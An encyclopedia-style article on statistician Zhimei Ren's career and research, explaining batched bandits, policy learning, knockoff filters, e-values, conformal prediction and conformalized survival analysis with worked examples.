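# Zhimei Ren: career and research in statistics, from Stanford to Wharton

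## Education, appointments and collaborators

Zhimei Ren is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. She develops methods that provably limit error when researchers pick promising candidates from a large pool or act on predictions from a model too complex to analyse. She earned her doctorate at Stanford under Emmanuel Candès, then spent two years at the University of Chicago with Rina Foygel Barber, and she still writes papers with people she met at both universities.

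### From Peking University to Wharton

According to her curriculum vitae, last updated in October 2024, Ren finished a bachelor's degree in statistics at Peking University in July 2016, after spending part of the previous year as a research intern at Yale. She completed her PhD at Stanford in June 2021. Candès supervised her dissertation, and Art Owen and Robert Tibshirani were also advisers and committee members.

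In her dissertation, *Model-free methods for multiple testing and predictive inference* (2021), Ren argued that analysts can seldom justify their assumptions about how complicated data arose, and that the algorithms they use, such as neural networks, are often too intricate for anyone to prove much about the results. She therefore built wrappers, which add a statistical guarantee to an algorithm's results without changing the algorithm. She used two existing toolkits, knockoffs and conformal prediction. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the candidate variables that serve as controls to tell real signals from chance. Conformal prediction puts error guarantees on any model's predictions by comparing new cases with held-out labelled ones. The dissertation won the Jerome H. Friedman Applied Statistics Dissertation Award in 2021.

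From July 2021 to June 2023 Ren was a postdoctoral researcher at Chicago with Barber. In the first year she was also an external adviser to the consulting firm Bain & Company. Chicago named her a Rising Star in Data Science in 2022. She gave a department seminar at Penn in February 2023 and joined the Wharton faculty that July. A year later she also became affiliated with Penn's programme in applied mathematics and computational science. Her Wharton profile page still listed her as an assistant professor in December 2026. Her teaching there includes a doctoral course, *Topics in Selective Inference and Predictive Inference*, whose two topics match those in her thesis title fairly closely.

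Ren is the principal investigator on a $180,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), "Trusted selective and predictive inference tools for modern data-driven applications", which runs from July 2024 to June 2027. The papers that NSF credits to the award include *Conformal Alignment*, on deciding when to trust the output of a large AI model. As of October 2024, she had two doctoral students: Xiaomeng Wang, who started in 2023, and Zhanran Lin, who started in 2024 and whom she co-advises with Yuxin Chen and Yuting Wei.

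Since 2023 she has also helped to run the International Seminar on Selective Inference, a weekly online series of 45-minute talks, each followed by 15 minutes led by an invited discussant. Selective inference covers statistical methods that stay valid when the analyst used the data to choose which questions or cases to study. Her fellow organisers include Lihua Lei of Stanford, who wrote a paper with her and Candès on predicting survival times.

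Ren has also co-written a few papers on quite different subjects: positron emission tomography, replication in brain imaging and a urine test for inherited metabolic disorders.

### How the collaborators met

Ying Jin, Ren's most frequent co-author in recent years, was also a student of Candès. She completed her Stanford PhD in 2024, with Dominik Rothenhäusler as second adviser, and then held a fellowship at the Harvard Data Science Initiative, according to *Model-free selective inference with conformal prediction*, the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' notice for her prize lecture. She joined the Wharton faculty in July 2025. Jin's publication list, *Papers*, includes six papers written with Ren between 2021 and 2025. The earliest, with Candès as third author, is about the effects of treatments on individuals.

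The *Group members* page of Barber's research group in Chicago lists Yu Gui as a doctoral student whom Barber advised with Cong Ma, and Ren as a postdoc from 2021 to 2023. Gui and Ren worked there with Barber and another of her students, Rohan Hore, on predicting survival times. Gui finished the PhD in 2025 and is now, according to Wharton's *Yu Gui* page, a postdoctoral researcher in the statistics department, working with Dylan Small and Ren.

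Gui, Jin and Ren published *Conformal Alignment* in 2024. Only Ren was at Wharton at the time, but within about a year all three were in the same department.

Ren has another set of co-authors for separate research on making decisions from data. Zhengyuan Zhou of New York University's Stern School is the most frequent, and Susan Athey of Stanford's business school co-wrote one of the main papers.

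### Decisions from limited feedback

Ren had early success with the multi-armed bandit problem. A learner faces K options, or arms, and each pull of an arm yields a noisy reward. The learner wants to collect as much reward as possible over T pulls without knowing in advance which arm is best. Regret, the usual measure of failure, is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. A learner who can revise the plan after each pull can keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, even in the worst case.

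As a student at Stanford, Ren wrote *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) with three fellow students, including Gao and Han. They studied how much performance a learner loses when it can revise its plan only between batches, as in a clinical trial where doctors treat a group of patients and wait for the results before designing the next round. The learner has M batches, and choices within a batch can depend only on results from earlier batches. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) had covered the case of two arms.

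Their procedure, batched successive elimination, pulls every surviving arm equally often within a batch. At the end of the batch it drops any arm whose average reward trails the leader's by more than a margin, and the margin shrinks as the pulls accumulate. In the last batch it commits to the arm with the best average. With well-chosen batch sizes, and leaving logarithmic factors aside, the worst-case regret is of the order

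$$\sqrt{K}\,T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

The exponent falls towards one half very quickly as M grows. Putting T at one million and ignoring constants as well gives a feel for it:

| Batches (M) | Regret grows like | Multiple of the fully adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | 10 |
| 3 | $T^{4/7}$ | 2.7 |
| 4 | $T^{8/15}$ | 1.6 |
| 5 | $T^{16/31}$ | 1.25 |

So a handful of revisions works nearly as well as a million. Earlier work on penalties for switching between arms had already shown that about log log T batches are enough in general, a number that barely grows with T. Gao and colleagues proved that, for any number of arms, the number of batches cannot be of a smaller order, even if the learner can choose the size of each batch after seeing the results so far. More batches are needed in the easier case where the best arm beats all others by a clear gap, because a fully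 adaptive learner then does much better than $\sqrt{KT}$, and matching it takes roughly log T batches. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2019, a distinction given to 0.5% of submissions, according to Ren's CV.

Ren and Zhengyuan Zhou extended batched learning to settings where the best choice depends on the individual. (Zhengyuan Zhou is not Zhengqing Zhou, the fourth author of the 2019 paper.) In a closely related problem, the learner has only existing data and cannot experiment further. For example, a hospital may have records of which treatment each patient received and how the patient fared, and want a rule for assigning future treatments. Such a rule is called a policy, and its value is the average outcome if everyone followed it.

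The standard estimate of a policy's value uses the cases in which the recorded action matches the policy, and divides each outcome by the probability that the action had at the time. If a patient had a 1% chance of getting the treatment, the outcome counts 100 times, to represent similar patients who got something else. The estimate is correct on average, but it becomes very noisy when it depends on a few such cases.

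Modern systems make learning from logs harder because they adapt as they collect data. A news site, for example, stops showing articles that readers ignore, so its logs contain less and less data about them. In *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), Zhan, Ren, Athey and Zhou worked out how well any method can learn a policy from such logs. Let $g_t$ be a lower bound on the probability of each action at time t. In the worst case, every method's expected loss relative to the best policy is at least of order $\sqrt{D/\sum_t g_t}$, where D measures the richness of the set of candidate policies. If $g_t$ is constant, the loss can shrink like $T^{-1/2}$, where T is the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. If $g_t$ falls like $t^{-1/2}$, the rate drops to $T^{-1/4}$, and halving the loss takes sixteen times the data. If $g_t$ falls faster than $1/t$,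 no amount of data guarantees a good policy. They also gave a method that achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. It weights each observation in proportion to $g_t$, so that the noisy late records count for less.

Requiring a minimum probability for every action is demanding, because adaptive systems are meant to drop bad actions. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, removed the requirement by changing how the learner chooses a policy. The usual, greedy learner takes the policy with the highest estimated value. Suppose policy A is truly worth 0.60 and its estimate is accurate to within 0.02, while policy B is worth 0.50 but the records contain few cases like it, so its estimate can be off by 0.30. The estimates might be 0.61 for A and 0.70 for B, in which case the greedy learner picks B because its estimate is too high. A pessimistic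 learner subtracts the margin of error first, compares 0.59 with 0.40, and picks A.

The proof that this works takes one line. Write $Q$ for a policy's true value, $\hat Q$ for the estimate and $R$ for the margin, and suppose that every estimate lies within its margin. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest $\hat Q - R$ and $\pi^*$ is the truly best one, then

$$Q(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat Q(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat Q(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\ \ge\ Q(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

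The loss is at most twice the margin for the best policy, so it no longer matters how badly the data cover the other policies. In the example above, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.04. Most of the paper deals with the hard part, which is finding margins that hold for all policies at once when the weights have no upper limit and the observations depend on one another.

If past practice hardly ever tried the best policy, the margin for it is wide and the guarantee is weak, but the learner still does about as well as any nearly optimal policy that the data cover. Dropping the floor also means the method needs more information. Zhan and colleagues needed only the probability of the action taken in each case, while Jin and colleagues need the probabilities of all the actions, including those not taken. That is realistic for an experiment or a logged algorithm but rarely for hospital records.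 They left the case of unknown probabilities to future work. Their simulations and tests on 33 real datasets showed a benefit from pessimism, and the *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2025.

### False discoveries and conformal prediction

A greedy learner picks the option that looks best, but part of that option's apparent advantage is luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any search through many candidates, whether or not a decision follows. Most of Ren's work addresses this general problem, using a small set of concepts.

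A p-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis, usually the hypothesis that a gene or drug has no effect. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value falls below any threshold t with probability at most t. This limits the risk of a false lead from a single test, but a laboratory that tests 1,000 useless compounds at a threshold of 0.05 can expect up to 50 false leads.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong selections among everything selected, counted as zero when nothing is selected. Older methods limited the chance of making even one mistake, which greatly reduces power, the expected share of the truly good candidates that a procedure selects. Someone screening compounds can tolerate a few false leads in a long list.

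The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the FDR below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with q/m, the next with 2q/m, and so on up to q. It then selects the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, along with all the smaller ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg tried their procedure on 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. At q = 0.05, the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, is below its threshold of 4 × 0.05/15, or about 0.013, and no larger p-value is below its own threshold, so the procedure selects four findings. A Bonferroni correction, the classical safeguard against any error, compares every p-value with 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, and selects only three, leaving out the finding about deaths.

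An FDR of 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so a given list may be less than 95% correct. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and later work extended it to p-values with a certain kind of positive dependence.

Conformal prediction does for forecasts what these methods do for tests. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the textbook that Ren's Chicago adviser co-wrote, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) build it on the single assumption that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without putting them back, although those are not independent. The method is called distribution-free because it does not assume that the data follow a bell curve or any other shape.

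The simplest version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data in two. The analyst trains a model on one part, using any method, then records the absolute error of the model's prediction for each case in the other part, the calibration set. With n such errors sorted in increasing order and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width of the interval is the error whose position is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.

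With 99 calibration errors and a target coverage of 90%, the half-width of the interval is the 90th smallest error, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. If that error is 4 days and the model predicts a hospital stay of 20 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 16 to 24 days. The new patient's own error is unknown, but if all 100 cases are exchangeable, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true value. Ties can only raise this probability, so the coverage is at least 90%.

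This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are valid but wide, possibly too wide to be useful.

The same ranking yields p-values. To test whether a new labelled case comes from the same population as the calibration set, the p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as its own, plus one, divided by n + 1. If 4 of 99 scores are that large, the p-value is 5/100. When many new cases share one calibration set, their p-values are not independent, because an unusual calibration set shifts all of them together. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is the positive kind of dependence under which BH still controls the FDR.

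The 90% in the example is an average over all patients who might turn up. If the new patients differ systematically from the calibration set, the 100 cases are not exchangeable and the ranking argument fails. Selection can also make the intervals unreliable, even without such a difference. A chemist who follows up only the compounds with the highest predicted activity is choosing those whose activity the model is most likely to have overestimated, and their intervals may contain the truth far less than 90% of the time.

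## Finding which variables matter, with repeatable results

Genetic studies search hundreds of thousands of variants at once for those that affect a disease. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, for example, recorded 377,749 variants in 4,913 British people, of whom 1,917 had Crohn's disease. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a harmless variant can correlate with the disease just because it is near a harmful one. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a variant still helps to predict the disease once all the others are known. A variant that does not help is called null.

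BH needs a p-value for each variant. When there are far more variants than people, valid p-values for this question are hard to get without strong assumptions about how the disease depends on the genes. Knockoffs don't need p-values.

### The knockoff filter

Barber and Candès introduced the knockoff filter in 2015. In 2018, Candès and three co-authors published the version that Ren mostly uses, which has three steps.

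First, the analyst generates an artificial copy of every variable without looking at the outcome, so the copies add no information about the disease beyond what the real variables provide. The copies mimic the correlations among the real variables so closely that swapping any variable with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and copies unchanged.

Second, the analyst fits a model to the real variables and the copies together and scores each variable against its copy. A common choice is the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of variable j and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy, the score is $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$. A variable that matters should get a large positive score, while a null variable's score is as likely to be negative as positive.

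Third, the filter uses the negative scores to estimate how many of the positive ones are due to luck. Null variables score above t about as often as they score below −t. For a target FDR of q, the threshold T is the smallest positive t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\ \le\ q,$$

and the filter selects every variable with a score of at least T. If 30 variables score at least t and two score −t or lower, the estimated FDR is 3/30, or 10%.

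The guarantee holds whatever the true relationship between the variants and the disease, and whatever model produced the scores. But to make good copies, the analyst has to know the joint distribution of the variables, at least approximately. That is often realistic in genetics, which has good models of how variants vary together.

Ren and Candès (2020), in *Knockoffs with Side Information*, made the filter more powerful by adding information from outside the dataset. The ordinary filter in effect ranks variables by the size of their scores and discards them, starting with the smallest, until the estimated FDR is low enough. Their adaptive version lets other evidence change the order. At each step it may use the sizes of all the scores, the outside information and the signs of the scores already discarded. It may not use the individual signs of the remaining scores, because the coin-flip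 argument depends on them. The FDR guarantee therefore holds even if the outside information is wrong. According to *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024), this was probably the first method of its type that could learn from the data how to use any kind of side information.

For Crohn's disease, Ren and Candès took the outside evidence from studies in East Asia and Belgium. At a target FDR of 10%, they found 33.3 variants on average, compared with 9 in the consortium's own analysis and 18 and 22.8 in two earlier knockoff analyses.

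The 33.3 is an average over 50 runs on the same data, because the random copies differ each time. This is a weakness of the method, since two scientists who run the same filter on the same dataset can get different lists of variants. Each list comes with a valid guarantee, but it's hard to know which one to follow up in the laboratory. Researchers often reported the variants that turned up in most runs, but nobody could say what error rate such a combined list had.

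### Keeping what most runs select

*Derandomizing Knockoffs* (Ren, Wei and Candès, 2020) gives an error guarantee for lists of this kind. The procedure runs the filter M times with fresh copies and records $\Pi_j$, the share of runs that select variable j. It keeps the variables with $\Pi_j\ge\eta$, where $\eta$ is usually one half. As M grows, the random differences between runs average out and the final list depends only on the data.

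Each run uses a variant of the filter that limits the expected number of false selections to v. It works down from the largest score in absolute value, selecting variables with positive scores, and stops at the v-th negative one. The guarantee for the combined list then follows from a short calculation. A null variable gets onto the final list only if $\Pi_j/\eta$ is at least 1, so the number of false selections V satisfies

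$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \le\ \sum_{j\ \text{null}}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Pi_j]}{\eta}\ \le\ \frac{v}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta$ at one half, this allows up to 2v false selections on average, twice as many as a single run allows. Ren and colleagues thought this bound was far too cautious. They proved that with 31 runs the bound falls to v under a mild condition, roughly that a null variable is never more likely to be selected in many runs than in few. Their simulations supported the condition.

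One simulation had 200 observations of 100 variables, 30 of which mattered, with v set to 1. At a medium signal strength, single runs made two or more false selections in 42 of 200 datasets, while the combined procedure did so in 6 and had slightly higher power.

They then applied the method to prostate cancer, using UK Biobank data on about 161,000 British men. They started with 4,072 variants flagged in an earlier meta-analysis and grouped neighbouring variants into clusters. When they limited the chance of any false selection to 10%, the procedure selected eight clusters, each containing a variant reported in other studies. When they instead allowed a 10% chance of three or more false selections, it found seven more clusters, which also matched earlier reports. These matches are encouraging, but they were likely because the candidate variants came from earlier prostate cancer research.

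Limiting the number of false selections suits a final, confirmatory study, while the FDR is the more natural target in an exploratory search. Ren and colleagues left open whether their idea could be adapted to control the FDR.

### Averaging e-values

Ren worked on that question with Barber in Chicago. Simply counting the runs that select a variable gives every selection equal weight, but a selection is stronger evidence in a run with few large negative scores than in a run with many. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, found weights that account for this difference and control the FDR.

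The weights come from the theory of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true hypothesis reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Wang and Ramdas had devised e-BH, a version of BH for e-values. With m hypotheses and a target FDR of q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least $m/(qk)$, and selects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values.

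It is easy to see why this works. If e-BH selects k hypotheses, each of them has $e_j\ge m/(qk)$, so its share of the list, $1/k$, is at most $q\,e_j/m$. Adding up over the true hypotheses gives

$$\text{false share of the list}\ \le\ \frac{q}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{true}} e_j .$$

The right-hand side is at most q on average if the e-values of the true hypotheses add up to at most m on average. Unlike the proofs for BH, this proof needs no assumption about how the e-values depend on one another.

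Ren and Barber showed that the knockoff filter had been a form of e-BH all along. Give each variable the value

$$e_j=\frac{m}{1+\#\{k: W_k\le -T\}}\ \text{ if } W_j\ge T,\qquad e_j=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Running e-BH on these values selects exactly the same variables as the filter. A single $e_j$ may average more than 1 for a null variable, so these are e-values only in a relaxed sense. But the total over all null variables still averages at most m because of the coin-flip symmetry, and this is enough for the proof.

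The fix is to run the filter many times, average each variable's e-values over the runs, and apply e-BH to the averages. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the runs are dependent because they share the same data. So if the null variables' e-values have an expected total of at most m in each run, their averaged e-values do too. The average of several valid p-values, by contrast, need not be a valid p-value.

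Suppose there are 100 variables and the target FDR is 0.10. Each run selects 24 variables and has one score at or below −T, so each selected variable gets 100/(1+1) = 50. The same twenty variables are selected in every run and average 50. The other four selections vary from run to run, and none of these other variables is selected in more than a quarter of the runs, so they average at most 12.5. To select k variables, e-BH needs k averages of at least 1000/k. For k = 20 the threshold is 50, which the twenty stable variables just meet. At most 16 of the others can average 12.5, and a list of 36 would need an average of about 27.8 for each variable, so e-BH selects exactly the twenty.

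However, the margin is thin. If each run instead selected 30 variables and had two scores at or below −T, a single run would still pass at 3/30, but each selected variable would get only 33.3. The twenty stable variables would then fall short of 50, and e-BH would select nothing. The unstable selections help a single run meet its target, but their values are low once averaged across runs. Ren and Barber therefore recommend a stricter target within each run, about half the final one. This choice affects the power but not the guarantee.

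They tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 observations and 600 or 800 variables, using 50 sets of copies. Repeated analyses of the same data agreed much more closely than with ordinary knockoffs, and the FDR was lower. Power was about the same when signals were reasonably strong, but lower when they were weak.

They also looked for HIV mutations linked to resistance to the drug lopinavir, using 1,840 samples and 219 mutations. Over 50 repetitions, the averaged method selected 63.5 mutations on average, and ordinary knockoffs selected 77.0. The averaged method selected nearly every mutation either almost always or almost never. It picked 63 mutations in more than half the repetitions, and 38 of these appeared in a Stanford reference list on drug resistance. Ordinary knockoffs picked the same 63 and 11 more, only one of which was on the list. This suggests that the selections lost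 by averaging are mostly false discoveries. The comparison can't confirm that the FDR was below 10%, because 25 of the 63 mutations were not on the list and there is no way to tell how many of those are real.

### Recovering the lost power

The main objection to the method is that e-BH is conservative, with an actual FDR often far below the target, so it misses true discoveries. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) attributes the problem in derandomized knockoffs to the averaging, and adds that correlated variables can also severely reduce power.

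The example above shows how averaging causes the loss. The proof for e-BH is tight only when each null variable's e-value is either zero or exactly at the threshold, which is nearly true in a single run of knockoffs. After averaging, many null variables have values like 12.5, which use up part of the error allowance without leading to a selection.

In *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, Lee and Ren (2024) had already proposed a way to recover the unused allowance. For each variable j, they hold the outcome and all the other variables fixed and redraw j many times from its known distribution given the others. The redrawn j has no effect of its own by construction, so running the whole procedure on each redrawn dataset shows how j's e-value behaves when j is null.

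The next step is to work out how far the bar can drop. Let $r_j$ be the size of the original list with variable j included. The boosted e-value is

$$e_j^{\text{boost}}=\frac{m}{q\,r_j}\ \text{ if }\ \hat c_j\,e_j\ge\frac{m}{q\,r_j},\qquad e_j^{\text{boost}}=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the largest factor that keeps the average of the new e-value, under the null hypothesis, no higher than that of the old one. The FDR guarantee therefore still holds. Lee and Ren also proved that the boosted list always contains the original one, so boosting can't lose a selection. The redrawing introduces some simulation error, for which they set aside a small extra allowance, such as 0.01 on top of a target of 0.10.

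Boosting helped most when few variables mattered. Ordinary knockoffs can't select fewer than ten variables at a target FDR of 0.10, because the estimated FDR for a list of nine is 1/9 even with no negative scores. In simulations with 500 observations and 200 variables, nine of which mattered, the averaged method had almost no power at several settings. When the signals were strong, boosting raised its power to nearly full, well above that of ordinary knockoffs.

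The method works only if the analyst can find something to hold fixed that makes it possible to compute how the e-value behaves under the null hypothesis. Knockoffs add no further requirement here, since the analyst already has to know the distribution of the variables. Lee and Ren acknowledge that finding something suitable to hold fixed can be difficult for more complex hypotheses.

### Grouped data and novelty detection

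E-values are also useful when the candidates are individual cases. In novelty detection, an analyst uses reference cases from one population, such as legitimate card payments, to flag new cases that don't belong to it. A calibration set of reference cases replaces the copies. With n calibration cases and a suitable threshold, a new case that scores above the threshold gets the e-value $(n+1)/(1+N)$, where N is the number of calibration cases that also score above the threshold. All other new cases get zero. Lee and Ren showed that e-BH then selects the same cases as BH does with conformal p-values.

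In novelty detection, the randomness comes from splitting the reference data into a training part and a calibration part. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023), by another group, applied the averaging idea to this problem. In a demonstration on artificial data, the method consistently flagged the same outliers when it combined ten splits.

Boosting helps in this setting too. Lee and Ren used data on 10,391 students, about a third of whom had been taught that intelligence can be developed. Among the rest, they looked for students who would have scored above a set level if they had received the same teaching. Boosting identified substantially more of them than the unboosted method, and about as many as another method that adds random choices to increase statistical power.

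Two papers that Ren co-wrote in 2025 extend this work. One of them, *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, deals with data that come in groups, such as pupils within schools. Pupils at one school resemble each other, so they aren't exchangeable with pupils from elsewhere. To account for this, the paper's method weights each data point by one over the size of its group, so each pupil in a school of 50 counts as a fiftieth and the whole school counts as one unit. Drawing one pupil at random from each school would also solve the problem, but it would waste data and make the result random again.

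*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) removes the need to split the reference data, which matters most when labelled cases are scarce or expensive. The method uses the full dataset to compute an e-value for each new case, then applies e-BH or the boosted version. The basic procedure involves no random choices and controls the FDR at any sample size. A weighted variant keeps that guarantee when ordinary new cases follow a different distribution from the reference data.

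## Prediction when the available data differ from the cases of interest

Reweighting also helps with ordinary prediction, where the labelled cases often differ from the cases of interest because of how researchers collected them. This is common in medical studies, which usually end while some patients are still alive, so researchers have only a minimum survival time for those patients. Statisticians call this censoring. If a patient joined 300 days before the study closed and was alive on the last day, the censoring time is 300 days and the survival time is unknown but longer.

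### A lower bound on survival

The usual tools for censored data have drawbacks. The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of a group still alive at each time without assuming a shape for the distribution, but it needs a good number of deaths in every group. The Cox model handles many characteristics at once, but it assumes that each one multiplies the risk of death by a fixed factor. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) showed how to add a conformal guarantee to any such model.

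Their aim was a lower bound on each patient's survival time that holds with a chosen probability. Write X for a patient's recorded characteristics, T for the survival time and $\hat L(X)$ for the bound. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(T\ge \hat L(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, at least 90% of future patients outlive their bounds. A low bound can mean that the patient is at high risk or that there is little data on similar patients, and both are reasons to look at the patient more closely.

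An easy way to get a valid lower bound on the survival time T is to bound the recorded time, which is the shorter of T and the censoring time C. The study has this recorded time for everyone, so ordinary conformal prediction can bound it. Nobody's survival time is shorter than their recorded time, so the bound holds for survival too. But it can be much lower than necessary. For example, if T and C are independent and exponentially distributed, and the mean of C is a quarter of the mean of T, the best bound on the recorded time is only a fifth of the best bound on survival time.

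Candès and colleagues proved that this caution is unavoidable without further information. If a method's bounds are valid for every distribution of the data, they must also be valid bounds on the recorded time. The extra information they used is how long researchers followed different kinds of patients, which is usually much easier to learn than how long those patients live.

Their method starts with a cutoff $c_0$ and keeps only the patients whose censoring time is at least $c_0$. The study records whether each of these patients died before the cutoff and, if so, when. So the shorter of $T$ and $c_0$ is known for all of them. The method predicts this quantity, so no bound can be higher than $c_0$.

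The remaining patients may not be typical, so the next step is to reweight them. Each one gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{P}(C\ge c_0\mid X=x)} .$$

Patients who were less likely to pass the cutoff count more, as in the standard estimate of a policy's value, so a patient with a 0.25 chance counts four times. Suppose the calibration set has 400 patients from each of two hospitals. All of the first hospital's patients pass the cutoff, but the second hospital joined the study late and its patients each have only a 0.25 chance. About 100 of them remain, with the first hospital's 400, and counting each of the 100 four times gives the two hospitals about equal weight again.

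The last step is weighted conformal prediction, which Barber and Candès had introduced with two co-authors in 2019. A model trained on separate data produces an initial bound for each calibration patient, and the patient's score is the amount by which this bound exceeds the observed value. The method then lowers a new patient's initial bound by $\eta$, the smallest correction for which the patients with scores above $\eta$, plus the new patient, account for at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. If the new patient comes from the second hospital, the total weight in the example is 400 + 400 + 4 = 804, and 10% of this is 80.4. The new patient accounts for 4, so the scores above $\eta$ can belong to at most 19 patients from the second hospital, or 76 from the first.

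A higher cutoff brings the predicted quantity closer to true survival, but it leaves fewer patients, some with very large weights. Candès and colleagues choose the cutoff using the training data so that the choice doesn't depend on the calibration data.

### What the guarantee needs

The method assumes that patients are drawn independently from one population, and that survival and censoring times are unrelated among patients with the same recorded characteristics. If the length of follow-up in a trial with several sites depends only on the site, for instance, recording the site is enough to meet the second assumption. A new treatment that appears midway through a study could violate it, because patients who join late have a shorter follow-up and more options for care.

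If the chances of passing the cutoff are known exactly, the guarantee holds at any sample size. Usually the researchers have to estimate them, and the guarantee becomes approximate. It is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data, the bounds are approximately valid if either the estimated chances or the survival model is accurate, and the researchers don't need to know which. If the survival model is accurate, the bounds are also approximately valid for each kind of patient, not just on average over all patients.

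No method can be guaranteed valid for each kind of patient without assumptions about survival. Candès and colleagues proved that a method with that guarantee would have to give almost every kind of patient a bound of zero at least 90% of the time. Validity can still be guaranteed within each of a few large groups, such as men and women.

In simulations with a target coverage of 90%, the Cox model and several other standard methods fell below the target in most settings. The bounds based on recorded time were valid but close to zero, while the new method's coverage was very close to 90%.

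Candès and colleagues then applied it to 14,861 people in the UK Biobank who had tested positive for COVID-19 before 21 January 2021, of whom 484 had died of it. They used eight characteristics, including age, body mass index and diabetes, with a cutoff of 14 days and a target coverage of 99%. They could not measure the coverage directly because some patients' follow-up ended before the bound. Counting all of these patients as failures gives a lower limit on the coverage, and counting them all as successes gives an upper limit. Both limits were very close to 99%. With a 14-day cutoff, the bounds can help to identify patients who might die within two weeks, but they can't separate a patient likely to live for a month from one likely to live for years.

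### Letting the cutoff vary

A single cutoff works badly when follow-up differs greatly between patients. Suppose a study followed half its patients for ten years and the other half for one. Any cutoff above one year discards the second half, while a cutoff of one year wastes most of the follow-up data on the first half. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022) solved this problem in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* by letting the cutoff depend on the patient.

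They start with a range of candidate bounds. For each level a, the model estimates the time $\hat q_a(x)$ by which a share a of patients with characteristics x will have died. To judge whether these bounds are too high, they only need to know which calibration patients died before their own candidate bound. This is known for every patient whose follow-up lasted at least that long, so the candidate bound itself can serve as the cutoff. For example, a frail patient with a candidate bound of three months can be used with only three months of follow-up.

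The estimated share of patients who die before their bound is

$$\hat\alpha(a)=\frac{\sum_i \hat w_a(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{T_i<\hat q_a(X_i)\le C_i\}}{\sum_i \hat w_a(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat q_a(X_i)\le C_i\}},$$

where $\hat w_a$ is one over the estimated chance that follow-up reaches the candidate bound. The procedure raises a for as long as this share stays at or below $\alpha$. A more stable version also caps the candidate bounds where follow-up tends to be short, which prevents very large weights.

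The new method is also doubly robust, but even with exact weights, its proven guarantee holds only up to a margin of error that shrinks as the calibration set grows. A fixed cutoff with exact weights needs no such margin.

In six simulated settings, the capped version stayed close to the 90% target. The fixed cutoff gave more cautious bounds where follow-up and survival differed sharply between groups, and more variable ones when there were ten characteristics. A test on real data used three weeks of records from 2,476 mobile app users to predict when each user's 14th active day would begin. This test was less demanding, with only 19.7% of the times censored. The adaptive bounds had almost exactly 90% coverage. The fixed cutoff had slightly more, and its results varied more between runs. The Cox model and a random forest fell below the target.

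Both versions need the censoring time of every patient, including those who died, which limits their use in practice. When the end of the study is the only cause of censoring, this is the time from the patient's entry to the closing date. But patients also move away or stop attending, and nobody can know when a patient who died would otherwise have dropped out. Using only patients with known censoring times would not help, since this selects people by how long they lived.

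As a partial remedy, Candès and colleagues proposed predicting the time until death or dropout, whichever comes first. Nobody dies before that time, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on survival time. This removes the excess caution due to the end of the study but not that due to dropout, so it works best when few patients drop out.

### Treatment effects on individuals

A treatment's effect on one person is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and researchers can never observe both. Knowing the average effect isn't enough to determine the effect on one person, because a drug that helps patients on average may do nothing for a particular patient.

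One solution is to predict the missing outcome. For a treated patient, a model trained on untreated patients can predict what would have happened without the treatment. Treated and untreated patients may differ, but weighting can correct for this if the relevant differences are all recorded. The weights are based on the chance of receiving the treatment, just as the weights for survival were based on the chance of passing the cutoff. Lei and Candès had worked out this case in 2020.

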